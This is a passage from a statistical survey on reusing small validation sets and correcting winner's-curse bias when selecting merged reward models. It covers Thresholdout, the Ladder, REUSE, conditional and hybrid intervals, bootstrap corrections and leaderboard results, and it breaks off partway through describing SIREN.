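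A trial this small detects only large differences. If exactly one of two finalists picks a correct answer on 20% of the 400 prompts, the standard error of the difference between them is $\sqrt{0.2/400}$, or 2.2 points. The trial could detect a 5-point gap but not a 1-point gap. That is still useful, because best-of-64 results in Kim and colleagues' study ranged from 26% to 56%. If people compare the finalists' picks directly, 200 comparisons give a standard error of 3.5 points, so one finalist needs to win about 57% of them for the result to be distinguishable from chance.

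Training trials are more realistic, but they take more compute and can be harder to interpret. The ten PPO policies in the table scored between 26.0% and 30.2% on 500 problems, and each score has a standard error of about 2 points. Training also varies from run to run, which is why Shang and colleagues averaged three runs for each reward model. Doing the same for three finalists would take nine runs. A team that plans to use reinforcement learning may still want one short run per finalist to check for obvious exploitation, such as steadily longer answers.

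When a trial cannot show which of the final reward models is best, the team can combine them. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models that differed only in seed and gave each response the lowest of the five scores. This prevented overoptimisation in best-of-N sampling, even with a quarter of the training labels reversed. Combining the models improved final quality over a single model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. But Eisenstein and colleagues found that combined reward models still rewarded formulaic answers when every model in the group did so.

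## Reusing a validation set by restricting its feedback

The amount of information a search gets about a validation set limits how closely it can fit that set. A team that cannot collect new pairs for every round can therefore reuse the old ones for longer by restricting the feedback from each evaluation.

An exact score on 400 pairs takes one of 401 values, which is about 8.6 bits of information, so 50 exact scores can carry more than 430 bits. If the search instead learns only whether each candidate beat the previous best, and stops after seven improvements, 50 candidates can produce about 16 million sequences of answers, or 24 bits.

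*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) turns this count into a guarantee. If the answers so far fit into $k$ bits, they can lead to at most $2^k$ different next candidates. If the validation score of any candidate fixed in advance is misleading with probability at most $\beta$, then the score of the candidate the search builds is misleading with probability at most $2^k\beta$. The earlier argument about a tree of candidates works the same way, but exact scores give the tree far more branches.

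### Thresholdout

The best-known method from that paper, Thresholdout, uses two labelled sets. The search can use the training set freely, but it can reach the holdout set only through the algorithm. The team chooses a threshold $T$, a noise level $\sigma$ and a budget $B$, and then:

1. The algorithm adds random noise to the threshold.
2. The search submits a candidate, and the algorithm calculates its accuracy on both sets.
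3. The algorithm adds fresh noise to the threshold and checks whether the gap between the two accuracies exceeds it.
4. If the gap is smaller, the algorithm returns the training accuracy. The search could have calculated that number itself, so it learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
5. If the gap is larger, the algorithm returns the holdout accuracy with noise added, reduces the budget by one and draws new noise for the threshold.
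6. When the budget reaches zero, the algorithm stops answering.

With a threshold of 4 points, a candidate that scores 80% on the training set and 79% on the holdout set would usually get the answer 80%. One that scores 82% and 75% would usually get something near 75%, such as 75.6%, and would use up one unit of budget. (The paper's introduction describes the noisy answer as the training average, which appears to be a slip, since that would not correct anything.)

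The noise follows a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric and has a sharp peak at zero. Its scale is $2\sigma$ for the threshold, $4\sigma$ for each comparison and $\sigma$ for the returned accuracy. The standard deviation is 1.4 times the scale.

The budget falls only when a candidate's two scores disagree. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of candidates can therefore grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number that overfit grows no faster than the square of that size.

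### Why differential privacy limits overfitting

The noise makes Thresholdout differentially private. Computer scientists developed differential privacy to publish statistics about a group of people without exposing any one person. A procedure $A$ has this property at level $\varepsilon$ if, for any two datasets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one item and any outcome $o$,

$$\Pr[A(S) = o] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(S') = o]$$

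If no single pair can change the outcome much, the search cannot tailor a candidate to particular pairs. Dwork and colleagues proved this in their 2014 paper. Their proof relies on the fact that nothing done with a private answer can make it less private, so the whole search, including the choice of the final candidate, stays private however a team reacts to the answers.

A short calculation shows how much protection this gives. Replace one holdout pair with a fresh one. The probability that the search ends on any particular candidate changes by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. On average, the final candidate must therefore be wrong on holdout pairs at least $e^{-\varepsilon}$ times as often as on fresh pairs. If its fresh-data accuracy is $p$, then

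$$\text{average upward bias} \le (1 - e^{-\varepsilon})(1-p)$$

At 75% accuracy, the limit is 2.4 points for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 9.8 points for $\varepsilon = 0.5$.

Changing one of the $n$ holdout pairs can change an accuracy by $1/n$. With the noise scales above, each unit of budget therefore adds $2/(\sigma n)$ to $\varepsilon$. With 10,000 holdout pairs and a noise level of 2 points, five units of budget give $\varepsilon = 0.05$, and the bias is at most 1.2 points. With 200 holdout pairs at the same noise level, one unit gives $\varepsilon = 0.5$. Reducing this to 0.1 would require a noise level of 10 points, and the error in the returned accuracy would typically be larger than the differences between the candidates.

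### An experiment with random labels

Dwork and colleagues tested the method on data with nothing to learn. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip. An imaginary analyst keeps the attributes whose correlation with the label has the same sign in both sets and is at least one standard error from zero in each. The analyst then builds a classifier that adds up the chosen attributes, reversing the sign of those with a negative correlation.

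About 5% of the attributes, or 500, pass both checks by luck. Each has a standard deviation of 1 and, on the holdout set, is shifted towards the right answer by about 0.015 on average. The sum of all 500 is shifted by 7.6, with a standard deviation of 22.4, so the classifier should be right on about 63% of holdout examples. This matches the paper, where a classifier with 500 attributes scored just over 63% on both sets, although its true accuracy was 50%.

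When the analyst could consult the holdout set only through Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to 50%. In another version of the experiment, 20 of the attributes carried a weak real signal, and the analyst still found a good classifier. With 10,000 holdout examples, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is only half a percentage point, so Thresholdout could add noise to its answers and still leave them accurate enough to be useful.

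### A merge search has no training set

A merge search involves no training, so a team would have to use other data in place of the training set. The preference pairs used to train the parent reward models are a poor choice because the merges would probably score too high on them, and the gap between those scores and the holdout scores would use up the budget even if the search had not overfitted.

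The natural substitute is an open set, drawn at random from the same labelled pairs as the holdout. With 400 pairs, each set gets 200. For a fixed candidate with 75% accuracy, the gap between its scores on the two sets has a standard error of 4.3 points. The gap would exceed a 4-point threshold by chance about 36% of the time, before Thresholdout adds any noise. Merges also tend to fail on the same pairs, so if one set happens to be harder, the gap will exceed the threshold for most candidates.

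Comparing each merge's lead over a fixed baseline would remove much of this shared error. At a disagreement rate of 7.5%, the standard error of the lead falls to 2.7 points. But one pair can change the lead by $2/n$ instead of $1/n$, so the same level of privacy requires twice as much noise.

A team could also use machine-labelled pairs as the open set and human-labelled pairs as the holdout, but the machine's labelling mistakes would then contribute to the gap and use up the budget even without overfitting. A few hundred pairs are also too few for Thresholdout, which suits large datasets.

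### The Ladder and its one-bit version

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competition leaderboards, where entrants mostly care about the best score so far. The organiser chooses a step size, say 2 points. If a new entry beats the displayed record by more than the step, the leaderboard shows its score, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise the display does not change. If the record is 76%, an entry scoring 77.5% leaves it unchanged, and one scoring 78.5% raises it to 78%.

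Reporting a score only when it beats the previous best defeats the majority attack, in which someone combines the coin-flip predictors that scored above 50%. Of 58 random predictors submitted in turn, only about five set a new best score, even when no minimum improvement is required, so the attacker learns very little about which of the others scored above 50%.

The Ladder's error is of order $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$ for $k$ adaptive entries, so it grows slowly with the number of entries. The cube root is a disadvantage on small sets because halving the error takes about eight times as many pairs, compared with four times under a square-root rate. The guarantee covers only the best score so far, because the Ladder gives no estimate for the other entries.

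Bertran and colleagues simplify the method further. Their version returns one bit, which tells the search whether the new candidate beat the previous best. The team fixes the maximum number of candidates and improvements in advance. With at most 50 candidates, the seventh improvement can come after any of $\binom{49}{6} \approx 14$ million sequences of answers, since the first candidate always counts as an improvement. Each sequence leads to one particular candidate, which the team could in principle have listed before seeing the validation set. With $N$ possible sequences, the accuracy of the current best candidate is within

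$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its validation score, except with probability $\delta$. Splitting a 5% chance of failure equally over seven improvements gives $\delta = 0.05/7$ for each and the following margins in percentage points:

| Improvement | Possible sequences | 5,000 pairs | 400 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2.4 | 8.4 |
| Second | 49 | 3.1 | 10.9 |
| Fourth | 18,424 | 3.9 | 13.9 |
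| Seventh | 14 million | 4.7 | 16.6 |

A more exact formula for right-or-wrong scores helps most when accuracy is high. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with 94% accuracy on 5,000 validation images, it reduced the final margin from 4.7 points to 2.5. For a reward model that scores 75% on 400 pairs, it reduces the downward margin at the seventh improvement from 16.6 points to only 15.8.

With 5,000 or more validation examples, the margins around the early and late models did not overlap, which proved that the search had made progress. With 400 pairs, the last model would have to score 25 points above the first for the margins not to overlap, so a search that starts at 75% would have to reach 100%.

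Restricting feedback does not improve the guarantee when the search space is small. On 400 pairs, the ordinary bound is about 10 points for 58 merges listed in advance and 11.5 points for 1,000 possible mixing weights. Both bounds hold even if the search sees every score. One-bit feedback is useful when the search could build far more merges than anyone could list, for example when every layer has its own mixing weight.

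### What one-bit feedback does to the search

The agents that Bertran and colleagues tested did no worse with one bit of feedback than with full scores, probably because their training strategies differed enough for a yes-or-no answer to distinguish them.

Neighbouring merges differ by much less. On 400 pairs with a disagreement rate of 7.5%, a merge that is truly 1 point worse than another scores higher about 23% of the time. A search that receives only the bit cannot distinguish this lucky win from a 10-point improvement. It also cannot average the scores of neighbouring settings, which was the most informative way to read the published search on 400 machine-labelled pairs. For a grid, hiding the scores may therefore do more harm than good.

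One-bit feedback also doesn't remove the ordinary winner's curse. If a team scores 58 equally good merges, the final record holder is the one with the highest score, whether or not anyone saw the other 57 scores. Its hidden score is as inflated as it would be with full feedback. The restriction only stops the search from using that lucky score to build further candidates.

### REUSE: testing each promotion

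Comparing two candidates on the same pairs takes less data than estimating each one's accuracy. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) combines paired comparisons with restricted feedback in a method called REUSE. In each round, the search proposes up to $K$ candidates, and REUSE tests each against the current system. REUSE returns to the search only which candidate, if any, replaced the current system.

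The test uses only the pairs on which exactly one of the two is right. If the new candidate is no better, it should win at most half of these on average. Suppose there are $M$ such pairs and the new candidate wins $n_+$ of them. The p-value is the probability of at least $n_+$ heads in $M$ fair coin flips:

$$\pi = \Pr\big[\text{Bin}(M, \tfrac12) \ge n_+\big]$$

This is an ordinary sign test, valid for two candidates chosen without looking at the validation set. REUSE extends it to adaptive searches by counting the possible promotion histories. For example, if a search tests eight candidates per round and has made one promotion before round 3, there are 16 possible histories, because the promotion could have gone to any of the eight candidates in either round. Each history determines the current system and the next eight candidates. All the comparisons are therefore fixed in advance, and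 REUSE divides the accepted chance of error among them.

At round $t$, after $p$ promotions, each comparison receives

$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}\,K^{p+1}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the total, usually 5%. The shares for all possible comparisons add up to no more than $\alpha$. REUSE spends half of each share on the sign test and half on a lower limit for the size of the gain. With probability at least 95%, every promotion in the whole run is then a real improvement.

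For a disagreement rate $d$, the smallest true gain that the test can reliably detect is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2d\,\ln(2/\delta_{t,p})}{n}}$$

With 400 pairs, eight candidates and 10% disagreement, $\delta_{1,0}$ is 0.0016 and the detectable gain in the first round is 6.0 points. The requirement then rises with each round and each promotion. The table gives the exact number of wins a candidate needs if it disagrees with the current system on 40 of the 400 pairs, with its lead in points in brackets:

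| Stage of the search | Eight candidates per round | One candidate per round | Detectable gain with 5,000 pairs, eight candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 31 of 40 (5.5) | 29 of 40 (4.5) | 1.7 |
| Round 2, after one promotion | 34 of 40 (7.0) | 31 of 40 (5.5) | 2.1 |
| Round 10, after two promotions | 38 of 40 (9.0) | 36 of 40 (8.0) | 2.9 |
| Round 50, after three promotions | impossible | 40 of 40 (10.0) | 3.6 |

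By round 50, with eight candidates per round, even a merge that won all 40 disagreements would fail the test.

### The Covertype experiment

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on Covertype, a public dataset for predicting the type of forest on a plot of land. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed up to eight changes to a classifier in each of 200 rounds. All methods shared 50,000 training examples and 20,000 development examples, on which the search received full results. Promotions depended on results from a separate evaluation set of 2,000 or 10,000 examples. The researchers used another 50,000 examples, hidden from every method, to check whether each promotion was a real improvement.

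Here are the results over 30 runs with the smaller evaluation set. "Elite" builds on one of the four highest-scoring systems at random.

| Method | Promotions | False promotions | Final gain on hidden data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote the highest score | 390 | 75 (19.2%) | 7.04 points |
| Elite | 429 | 89 (20.7%) | 6.72 points |
| Test each candidate at the 5% level | 193 | 4 (2.1%) | 6.45 points |
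| Divide 5% over all 1,600 comparisons | 38 | 0 | 2.35 points |
| REUSE | 97 | 0 | 7.02 points |

REUSE eliminated the false promotions, but promoting the highest-scoring system each time led to an equally good final system. Most of the false promotions were small mistakes (the worst lost 0.89 points), and later improvements made up for them. The reused evaluation set overstated the final gain by 0.43 points with 2,000 examples and 0.15 with 10,000. With 400 examples, the overstatement might be 1 to 2 points, but this is a rough extrapolation from two noisy figures.

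REUSE also relied heavily on the development set, which was ten times the size of the evaluation set. A candidate had to show a clear gain there before REUSE tested it on the evaluation set. In a follow-up with ten new runs, the default version used the evaluation set only about four times per run. Sun and colleagues also tried a version that tested one candidate on the evaluation set in every round. It made no false promotions either, but with 2,000 examples it averaged only one promotion per run. A team with 400 pairs in total has no large development set for this screening.

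To check that the final test mattered, they reduced the development set to 500 examples, which let weaker candidates reach it. With 10,000 evaluation examples, REUSE accepted 47 real improvements over ten runs and rejected all nine candidates that were no better. Without the test, there were six false promotions. The final systems were about equally good with and without the test in this case too.

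REUSE can also report a guaranteed minimum for the total gain. With 2,000 examples, the minimum from comparing the final system directly with the starting one averaged 3.1 points, less than half the real gain of 7.0. With 10,000 examples, it averaged 5.3 points, and the real gain was 7.2.

### Requiring a minimum lead

A simpler rule accepts a new candidate only if it leads by a fixed margin. *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to programming agents that write notes for themselves as they work. An agent keeps a new set of notes only if its solve rate on a fixed panel of 50 validation tasks is at least 2 percentage points higher with the notes than without them.

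The margin limits the number of acceptances, because each one raises the recorded score by at least 2 points and the score cannot exceed 100%. A merge search that starts at 75% could accept at most 12 candidates, however long it ran.

Li and colleagues use this limit to calculate how large the validation set must be. They count the possible histories as REUSE does and ask how much an accepted change could secretly reduce performance. To a first approximation, the required number of examples is

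$$n \approx \frac{2 s^2 L}{g^2}$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of the difference between the two systems on one example, $L$ is the logarithm of the number of histories divided by the accepted chance of error, and $g$ is the measured lead plus the largest hidden loss the team will tolerate. For seven accepted changes in 60 decisions, $L$ is about 27.

With a measured lead of 5.8 points in their setting, 136 tasks limit the hidden loss from each accepted change to 10 points, and 396 tasks limit it to 2. If two merges disagree on 10% of pairs, the measured lead is 2 points and the tolerated loss is 2 points, the exact version of the formula requires about 3,800 pairs. With 400 pairs, it limits the hidden loss only to about 12 points. Merges that disagree on 10% of pairs can't differ by more than 10 points, so this limit adds no information.

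The rule worked well even though the panel of 50 tasks was smaller than any size in the table of recommendations. Over 12 combinations of model and code repository, agents that checked their notes gained 14.9 points on held-out tasks, compared with 0.9 for agents that kept every note. For one of these combinations, the final success rate was 80.0% without validation, 85.0% with a panel of 10 tasks, 92.0% with 30 and 92.3% with 50. Many of the rejected notes must have been useless or harmful, so even a rough check helped. A rough check helps less in a merge search that has already discarded its broken merges.

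### Fresh pairs for every candidate

The alternative to careful reuse is to draw new pairs for each test. Dividing 400 pairs among ten rounds leaves 40 per round. If the two candidates disagree on 10% of pairs, only four pairs per round distinguish them, and even a 4–0 result has a p-value of 1/16.

Any of the methods above would repeat the machine labeller's mistakes, and so would fresh pairs labelled by the same machine. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes two fresh samples for every candidate. One is used to measure the candidate's lead according to the automatic evaluator, and the other to compare that evaluator with a more trustworthy one, such as a panel of people.

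In a simulation, the evaluator overrated every candidate by 25 points. A rule that used its scores without correction accepted at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 of 3,000 searches, while the corrected rule never did. But with 5,000 examples in each sample, the corrected rule accepted only 66% of candidates that were truly 25 points better. Lonkar's planning formula requires even larger samples for small gains, with about 54,000 evaluation examples and 214,000 for the correction to reliably accept the first candidate when its true gain is 5 points above the required minimum. These sizes are far larger than necessary because the formula uses only the range of the scores and doesn't account for how little they vary.

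### How much of the caution is avoidable

Worst-case guarantees protect against a search designed to extract the validation labels, but ordinary searches are much less dangerous. Promoting the highest-scoring candidate did as well as REUSE on Covertype, and agents that saw full scores barely overfitted 5,000 examples. Sun and colleagues show that the rising standard of proof is partly unavoidable, because for a broad class of similar tests, a lower standard would let an adversarial search force a false promotion. A merging algorithm is not adversarial, so a team may reasonably accept a weaker guarantee.

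Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid worst-case assumptions in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*. They note that the general bounds are often no better than splitting the data. Their method, Guess and Check, uses one part of the data to guess each answer and its margin of error by any convenient rule, and the other part only to check the guess. A successful check reveals very little, so the margins stay narrow. A failed check reveals more and widens the later margins. When the guesses are good, the guarantees can be orders of magnitude better than the worst-case ones.

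Ordinary sampling error would remain even with better theory. If a team splits 400 pairs in half for Guess and Check, a single candidate with 75% accuracy on the 200 checking pairs has a 95% margin of error of about 6 points, even if nobody has used those pairs before.

If one comparison is planned in advance and the two models disagree on 40 of 400 pairs, a candidate must win 26 of the 40 to pass a sign test at the 5% level, which is a lead of 3 points. REUSE requires a lead of 5.5 points in its first round with eight candidates. A perfect theory of adaptive search could therefore lower that requirement by at most 2.5 points.

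A gain as large as DogeRM's 17 points in mathematics would pass easily on 400 pairs, but a real 1-point gain from a finer choice of mixing weight almost never would. A rejection is therefore weak evidence that the candidate is no better. For gains this small, the team can treat the candidates as tied and choose on other grounds, such as a best-of-N trial.

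## Estimating the true quality of the selected winner

Once a team has chosen its merge, it still needs to know how accurate the merge is. Selective inference is the branch of statistics that deals with estimating a quantity from the same data used to pick it.

The first three methods share one example. A team scores five merges on 400 pairs, and the errors in the five scores are independent. The winner scores 80%, so its standard error is 2 points, and the ordinary 95% interval runs from 76.1% to 83.9%. That interval would be the same whatever the other four merges scored, even though a merge that won by one pair is much more likely to have won by luck than a merge that won by 16.

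### Intervals wide enough for all candidates

The simplest solution is to widen every candidate's interval until all five are right at once with 95% probability. The winner's interval is then right at least as often, whichever merge wins. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing the accepted chance of error $\alpha$ equally among the $k$ candidates:

$$s_w \pm z_{1-\alpha/(2k)} \times \text{SE}$$

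Here $s_w$ is the winner's score, and a standard normal draw falls below $z_q$ with probability $q$. For five candidates the multiplier is 2.58 instead of 1.96, and the interval runs from 74.8% to 85.2%. For 58 candidates the multiplier is 3.33 and the margin is 6.7 points.

The correction is valid for any correlation between the candidates' errors, but it is wider than necessary when candidates make the same mistakes. A team with a table of each candidate's right and wrong answers can simulate the multiplier instead. With 58 merges and a correlation of 0.8, the multiplier would be about 2.8.

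These intervals are still centred on a score that is probably too high, so much of the upper half is wasted. In *Infer-and-widen, or not?*, Perry, Xu and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 equally good candidates, added random noise to the scores and picked the highest. They then calculated the narrowest interval centred on the winner's original score that would contain the true value as often as promised. Nobody could calculate this in practice without knowing the true values. Even so, this interval was wider on average than one that corrected for the selection.

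### Intervals conditional on having won

The conditional approach starts from the fact that the team is looking at this merge only because it won. If the runner-up scored $\ell$, the winner must have scored more than $\ell$. Its score therefore follows a truncated normal distribution, which is a normal curve with everything below $\ell$ removed. If the merge's fresh-data accuracy is $p$, the probability that a winning score $S$ is at least as high as the observed one is

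$$\Pr(S \ge s_w \mid S > \ell) = \frac{1-\Phi\big((s_w-p)/\text{SE}\big)}{1-\Phi\big((\ell-p)/\text{SE}\big)}$$

The 95% interval contains every $p$ for which this probability lies between 2.5% and 97.5%.

If the runner-up scored 76%, the interval runs from 75.3% to 83.9%, almost the same as the ordinary interval. If the runner-up scored 79%, the lower limit falls to 65.0%. If it scored 79.75%, one pair behind the winner, the interval runs from 20.9% to 82.4%. The normal approximation is unreliable that far below the observed score, so this last interval effectively has no useful lower limit. A poor merge would rarely win, but when it did, it would usually win by very little, so a narrow win is consistent with almost any accuracy below the observed score. Neufeld and colleagues cite a 2021 proof that the average width of such intervals is infinite.

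The problem is milder when merges make the same mistakes. If two merges' scores have a correlation of 0.8 and equal standard errors, a 1-point drop in one comes with an average drop of 0.8 points in the other. The winner's score would therefore have to fall by 1.25 points, rather than 0.25, to lose a one-pair lead. In general, with correlation $\rho$, the drop needed to erase a lead is $1/(1-\rho)$ times the lead. At a correlation of 0.8, the interval for a one-pair win runs from 67.9% to 83.7%.

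### The hybrid

The economists Isaiah Andrews, Toru Kitagawa and Adam McCloskey combined the two approaches in *Inference on Winners* (2024). They spend a small part $\beta$ of the accepted error, such as a tenth, on a very wide simultaneous interval. They then calculate a conditional interval as if the truth were certain to lie inside the wide one. If $c$ is the multiplier of the wide interval, the probability becomes

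$$\frac{\Phi(c)-\Phi\big((s_w-p)/\text{SE}\big)}{\Phi(c)-\Phi\big(\max\{(\ell-p)/\text{SE},\,-c\}\big)}$$

The hybrid interval contains every $p$ in the wide interval for which this value lies between $\eta/2$ and $1-\eta/2$, where $\eta = (\alpha-\beta)/(1-\beta)$. In the example, $\beta$ is 0.5%, $c$ is 3.29 and $\eta$ is 4.5%. The wide interval runs from 73.4% to 86.6%, so the hybrid interval cannot extend beyond that range.

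Here are the 95% intervals for the winner that scored 80%:

| Method | Runner-up at 76% | Runner-up at 79% | Runner-up at 79.75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 to 83.9 | 76.1 to 83.9 | 76.1 to 83.9 |
| Simultaneous | 74.8 to 85.2 | 74.8 to 85.2 | 74.8 to 85.2 |
| Conditional | 75.3 to 83.9 | 65.0 to 83.6 | 20.9 to 82.4 |
| Hybrid | 75.2 to 84.0 | 73.5 to 83.7 | 73.4 to 82.5 |

The hybrid interval is almost as short as the conditional interval after a clear win, and after a narrow one it shifts downwards but remains useful. It is still about 9 to 10 points wide, so a team cannot determine from these 400 pairs whether its merge is better than an existing model at 78%.

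### Which promise holds for this winner

If the team repeated its search with thousands of fresh validation sets, different merges would win on different sets. The simultaneous and hybrid intervals would contain the winner's true quality at least 95% of the time across all repetitions. The conditional interval would also contain it 95% of the time among only the repetitions that merge A won, and likewise for merge B. Of the three, only the conditional interval has a coverage guarantee specific to the merge the team selected.

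Neufeld and colleagues show what an average can hide. In their simulation, one candidate was four standard errors better than all the others, and the intervals were meant to be right 90% of the time:

| | Bonferroni | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| All datasets | 98.3% | 85.2% |
| The best candidate won | 100% | 93.6% |
| Another candidate won | 81.1% | 0% |

The Bonferroni intervals achieved their stated coverage on average, but they missed the winner's true quality too often when the wrong candidate won. A team in that position has picked a worse model and is also too confident in its estimate of that model's quality.

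Neufeld and colleagues prefer conditional intervals, although they accept that these can be so demanding that an average guarantee is more realistic. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, argue that the choice depends on the question. A claim about a named winner needs a conditional guarantee, but an average guarantee may be enough for a claim about whichever candidate wins, such as how well a merge search usually does.

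### Holding back data or adding noise

Conditional intervals become very wide because selecting the winner can use up nearly all the information in the scores. The alternative is to hold some of that information out of the selection.

In sample splitting, the team selects a winner using a share $\varepsilon$ of the pairs and estimates its accuracy on the rest. An ordinary confidence interval computed on the remaining pairs is valid conditional on which candidate was selected, however the team made its choice and even if nobody recorded the steps. The standard error rises from SE to $\text{SE}/\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}$. With an even split of the 400 pairs, the standard error is 2.8 points and the margin of error is 5.5 points.

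Selecting on fewer pairs leads to a worse choice. In the earlier example with 58 merges, a disagreement rate of 7.5% and a 1-point spread in true accuracy, using 200 pairs instead of 400 raises the selection regret from about 0.65 to 0.95 points.

Data thinning splits the scores themselves. For each score $s$, the team draws normal noise $\zeta$ with mean zero and variance $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\text{SE}^2$, and calculates

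$$s^{\text{sel}} = \varepsilon s + \zeta, \qquad s^{\text{inf}} = s - s^{\text{sel}}$$

The method picks the candidate with the highest $s^{\text{sel}}$ and estimates its accuracy as $s^{\text{inf}}/(1-\varepsilon)$. The two parts are independent because the noise enters them with opposite signs and exactly cancels the covariance from the shared score, $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\text{SE}^2$. The standard error is the same as with splitting.

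Thinning is mainly useful when only total scores are available, as in the published merge search on 400 machine-labelled pairs. But if candidates share mistakes, the noise it adds must have the same correlations as the scores, and these can't be determined from the totals. A team that has the results for every pair should split the pairs instead.

Data carving recovers some of the information that data splitting discards. The team selects a winner using one part of the pairs but estimates its accuracy from all of them, correcting only for its win on the first part. The winner's overall score is then a weighted average of its score on the first part, which follows a truncated normal distribution, and its score on the second, which follows an ordinary normal distribution. Neufeld and colleagues report a proof that carving is strictly more powerful than splitting. However, the calculations can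 be difficult, and little ready-made software exists for them.

Bakshi and colleagues use all the data for both steps but choose the winner by a weighted lottery. With $k$ candidates, the probability of choosing candidate $j$ is proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{s_j}{\tau D}\right)$$

where $D$ is the standard deviation of the candidates' scores, plus a tiny adjustment for ties, and $\tau$ sets how random the lottery is. On average, the chosen candidate's validation score is at most $\tau D \ln k$ below the top one. If 58 merges have scores with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, setting $\tau = 0.06$ limits this average loss to about 0.35 points.

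The lottery makes the correction easy because the team knows exactly how likely each candidate was to be chosen at any given set of scores. The correction multiplies the normal density of the winner's score by that probability instead of applying a hard cut-off. In the paper's first example, the truncated normal intervals were nearly six times as long as the lottery's. Sample splitting gave intervals closer in length to the lottery's but chose noticeably worse candidates. The team has to run the lottery when it makes the choice, so it cannot apply this correction later to a merge that it picked for having the top score.

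### Resampling fewer pairs than the team has

A team may only want to know how many points to subtract from the winner's score. The bootstrap can estimate this by imitating the draw of a new validation set. In its ordinary form, the team draws 400 pairs at random from its own 400, with repeats allowed, and finds the candidate that scores highest on them. It then subtracts that candidate's score on the original pairs from its score in the resample. The average difference over thousands of resamples is the estimated bias. Each draw takes a pair together with every candidate's result on it, so the resamples preserve the mistakes that candidates share.

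The ordinary bootstrap fails when candidates are truly tied. Suppose all the merges are equally good, but one leads by 2 points on the original pairs through luck. The resamples are drawn from those pairs, so they tend to reproduce the lead as if it were real. The same merge then wins too often, and the resamples understate how much luck inflated its score.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, fix this with the m-out-of-N bootstrap, which draws only $m$ of the $N$ pairs each time. Smaller resamples are noisier, so accidental leads on the original pairs matter less. The noise also makes the winner's excess too large, and the correction scales it back down:

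$$\hat b = \sqrt{\frac{m}{N}} \times \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\Big(s^{(b)}_{w_b} - s_{w_b}\Big)$$

$B$ is the number of resamples and $w_b$ is the winner of resample $b$. Its score in that resample is $s^{(b)}_{w_b}$, and its score on all $N$ pairs is $s_{w_b}$. The team subtracts $\hat b$ from the top score.

The earlier formula that separates luck from merit shows how much difference $m$ makes. If all the candidates are equally good and have the same correlation, the average correction captures this share of the true bias:

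$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+m/N}}$$

The ordinary bootstrap, with $m = N$, captures 71% of the bias. With 400 pairs, Xu and colleagues' default of $m = N^{0.9}$ draws 219 pairs and captures 80%, while $m = N^{0.6}$ draws 36 and captures 96%. Their own simulation gave similar results for two models half a point apart on 500 tasks, where the correction removed about 82% of the bias with an exponent of 0.9 and 96% with 0.6.

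Small resamples make the method overcorrect when one candidate really is better. With two models 10 points apart, the true bias was less than 0.01 points, but the method subtracted 0.18 points with an exponent of 0.9 and 0.82 points with an exponent of 0.6.

For a grid of about 50 merges, 0.6 looks like a reasonable exponent. In a larger simulation with 50 models, this exponent was among the most accurate when the models were tied or close together. With 500 tasks and well-separated models, its typical error was about 4% higher than the best exponent's. These errors are averaged over all ranks, not measured for the winner alone, and the simulated models did not share mistakes, so choosing 0.6 is a judgement.

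### Corrections on public leaderboards

Xu and colleagues applied the correction to 14 leaderboards for language models. The top score fell by 0.09 to 3.86 points, and by more than 1 point on seven of them. Here are five:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Correction to the top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, following instructions | 50 | 81 | 3.86 |
| Tau2, airline customer service | 50 | 7 | 3.07 |
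| SWE-bench Pro, programming | 395 | 14 | 0.87 |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 500 | 173 | 0.90 |
| WildBench, judged chat responses | 988 | 63 | 0.09 |

With only 50 tasks, the airline benchmark needed a larger correction for its seven models than SWE-bench Verified did for 173.

Two systems shared first place on SWE-bench Verified at 79.2%, and the correction lowered their score by 0.9 points to 78.3%. A robustness check in the same paper gave a slightly larger correction of 1.1 to 1.2 points. The benchmark's record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

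The resamples also show how uncertain the ranking is. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the resamples, and the third-placed system came first in 26.4%. A merging team could use figures like these to choose candidates for a best-of-N trial.

To check the correction, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks in half at random, 200 times. They ranked the models and calculated the correction on one half, then scored the winner on the other. Without the correction, the winner's score was off by 2.38 points on average over the 14 benchmarks. With it, the error was 0.73 points. (These are the sizes of each benchmark's average error, so the noise of individual splits mostly cancels out.)

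In a simulation modelled on SWE-bench Verified, the correction cut the average bias in the winner's score from 1.41 points to 0.21, but the typical error (root mean square) fell only from 1.97 points to 1.55. Most of the remaining error was ordinary sampling noise. The correction also applies to a rank rather than to a particular model, so the reduction in bias holds on average over whichever candidate comes first.

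### SIREN and the value of a selection rule

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose evaluating the rule that picks from a shortlist instead of the one candidate it happened to pick. Their method, SIREN, starts after a search has finished:

1. The team freezes a shortlist of candidates and sets aside evaluation items that the search never used.
2. It splits the items at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
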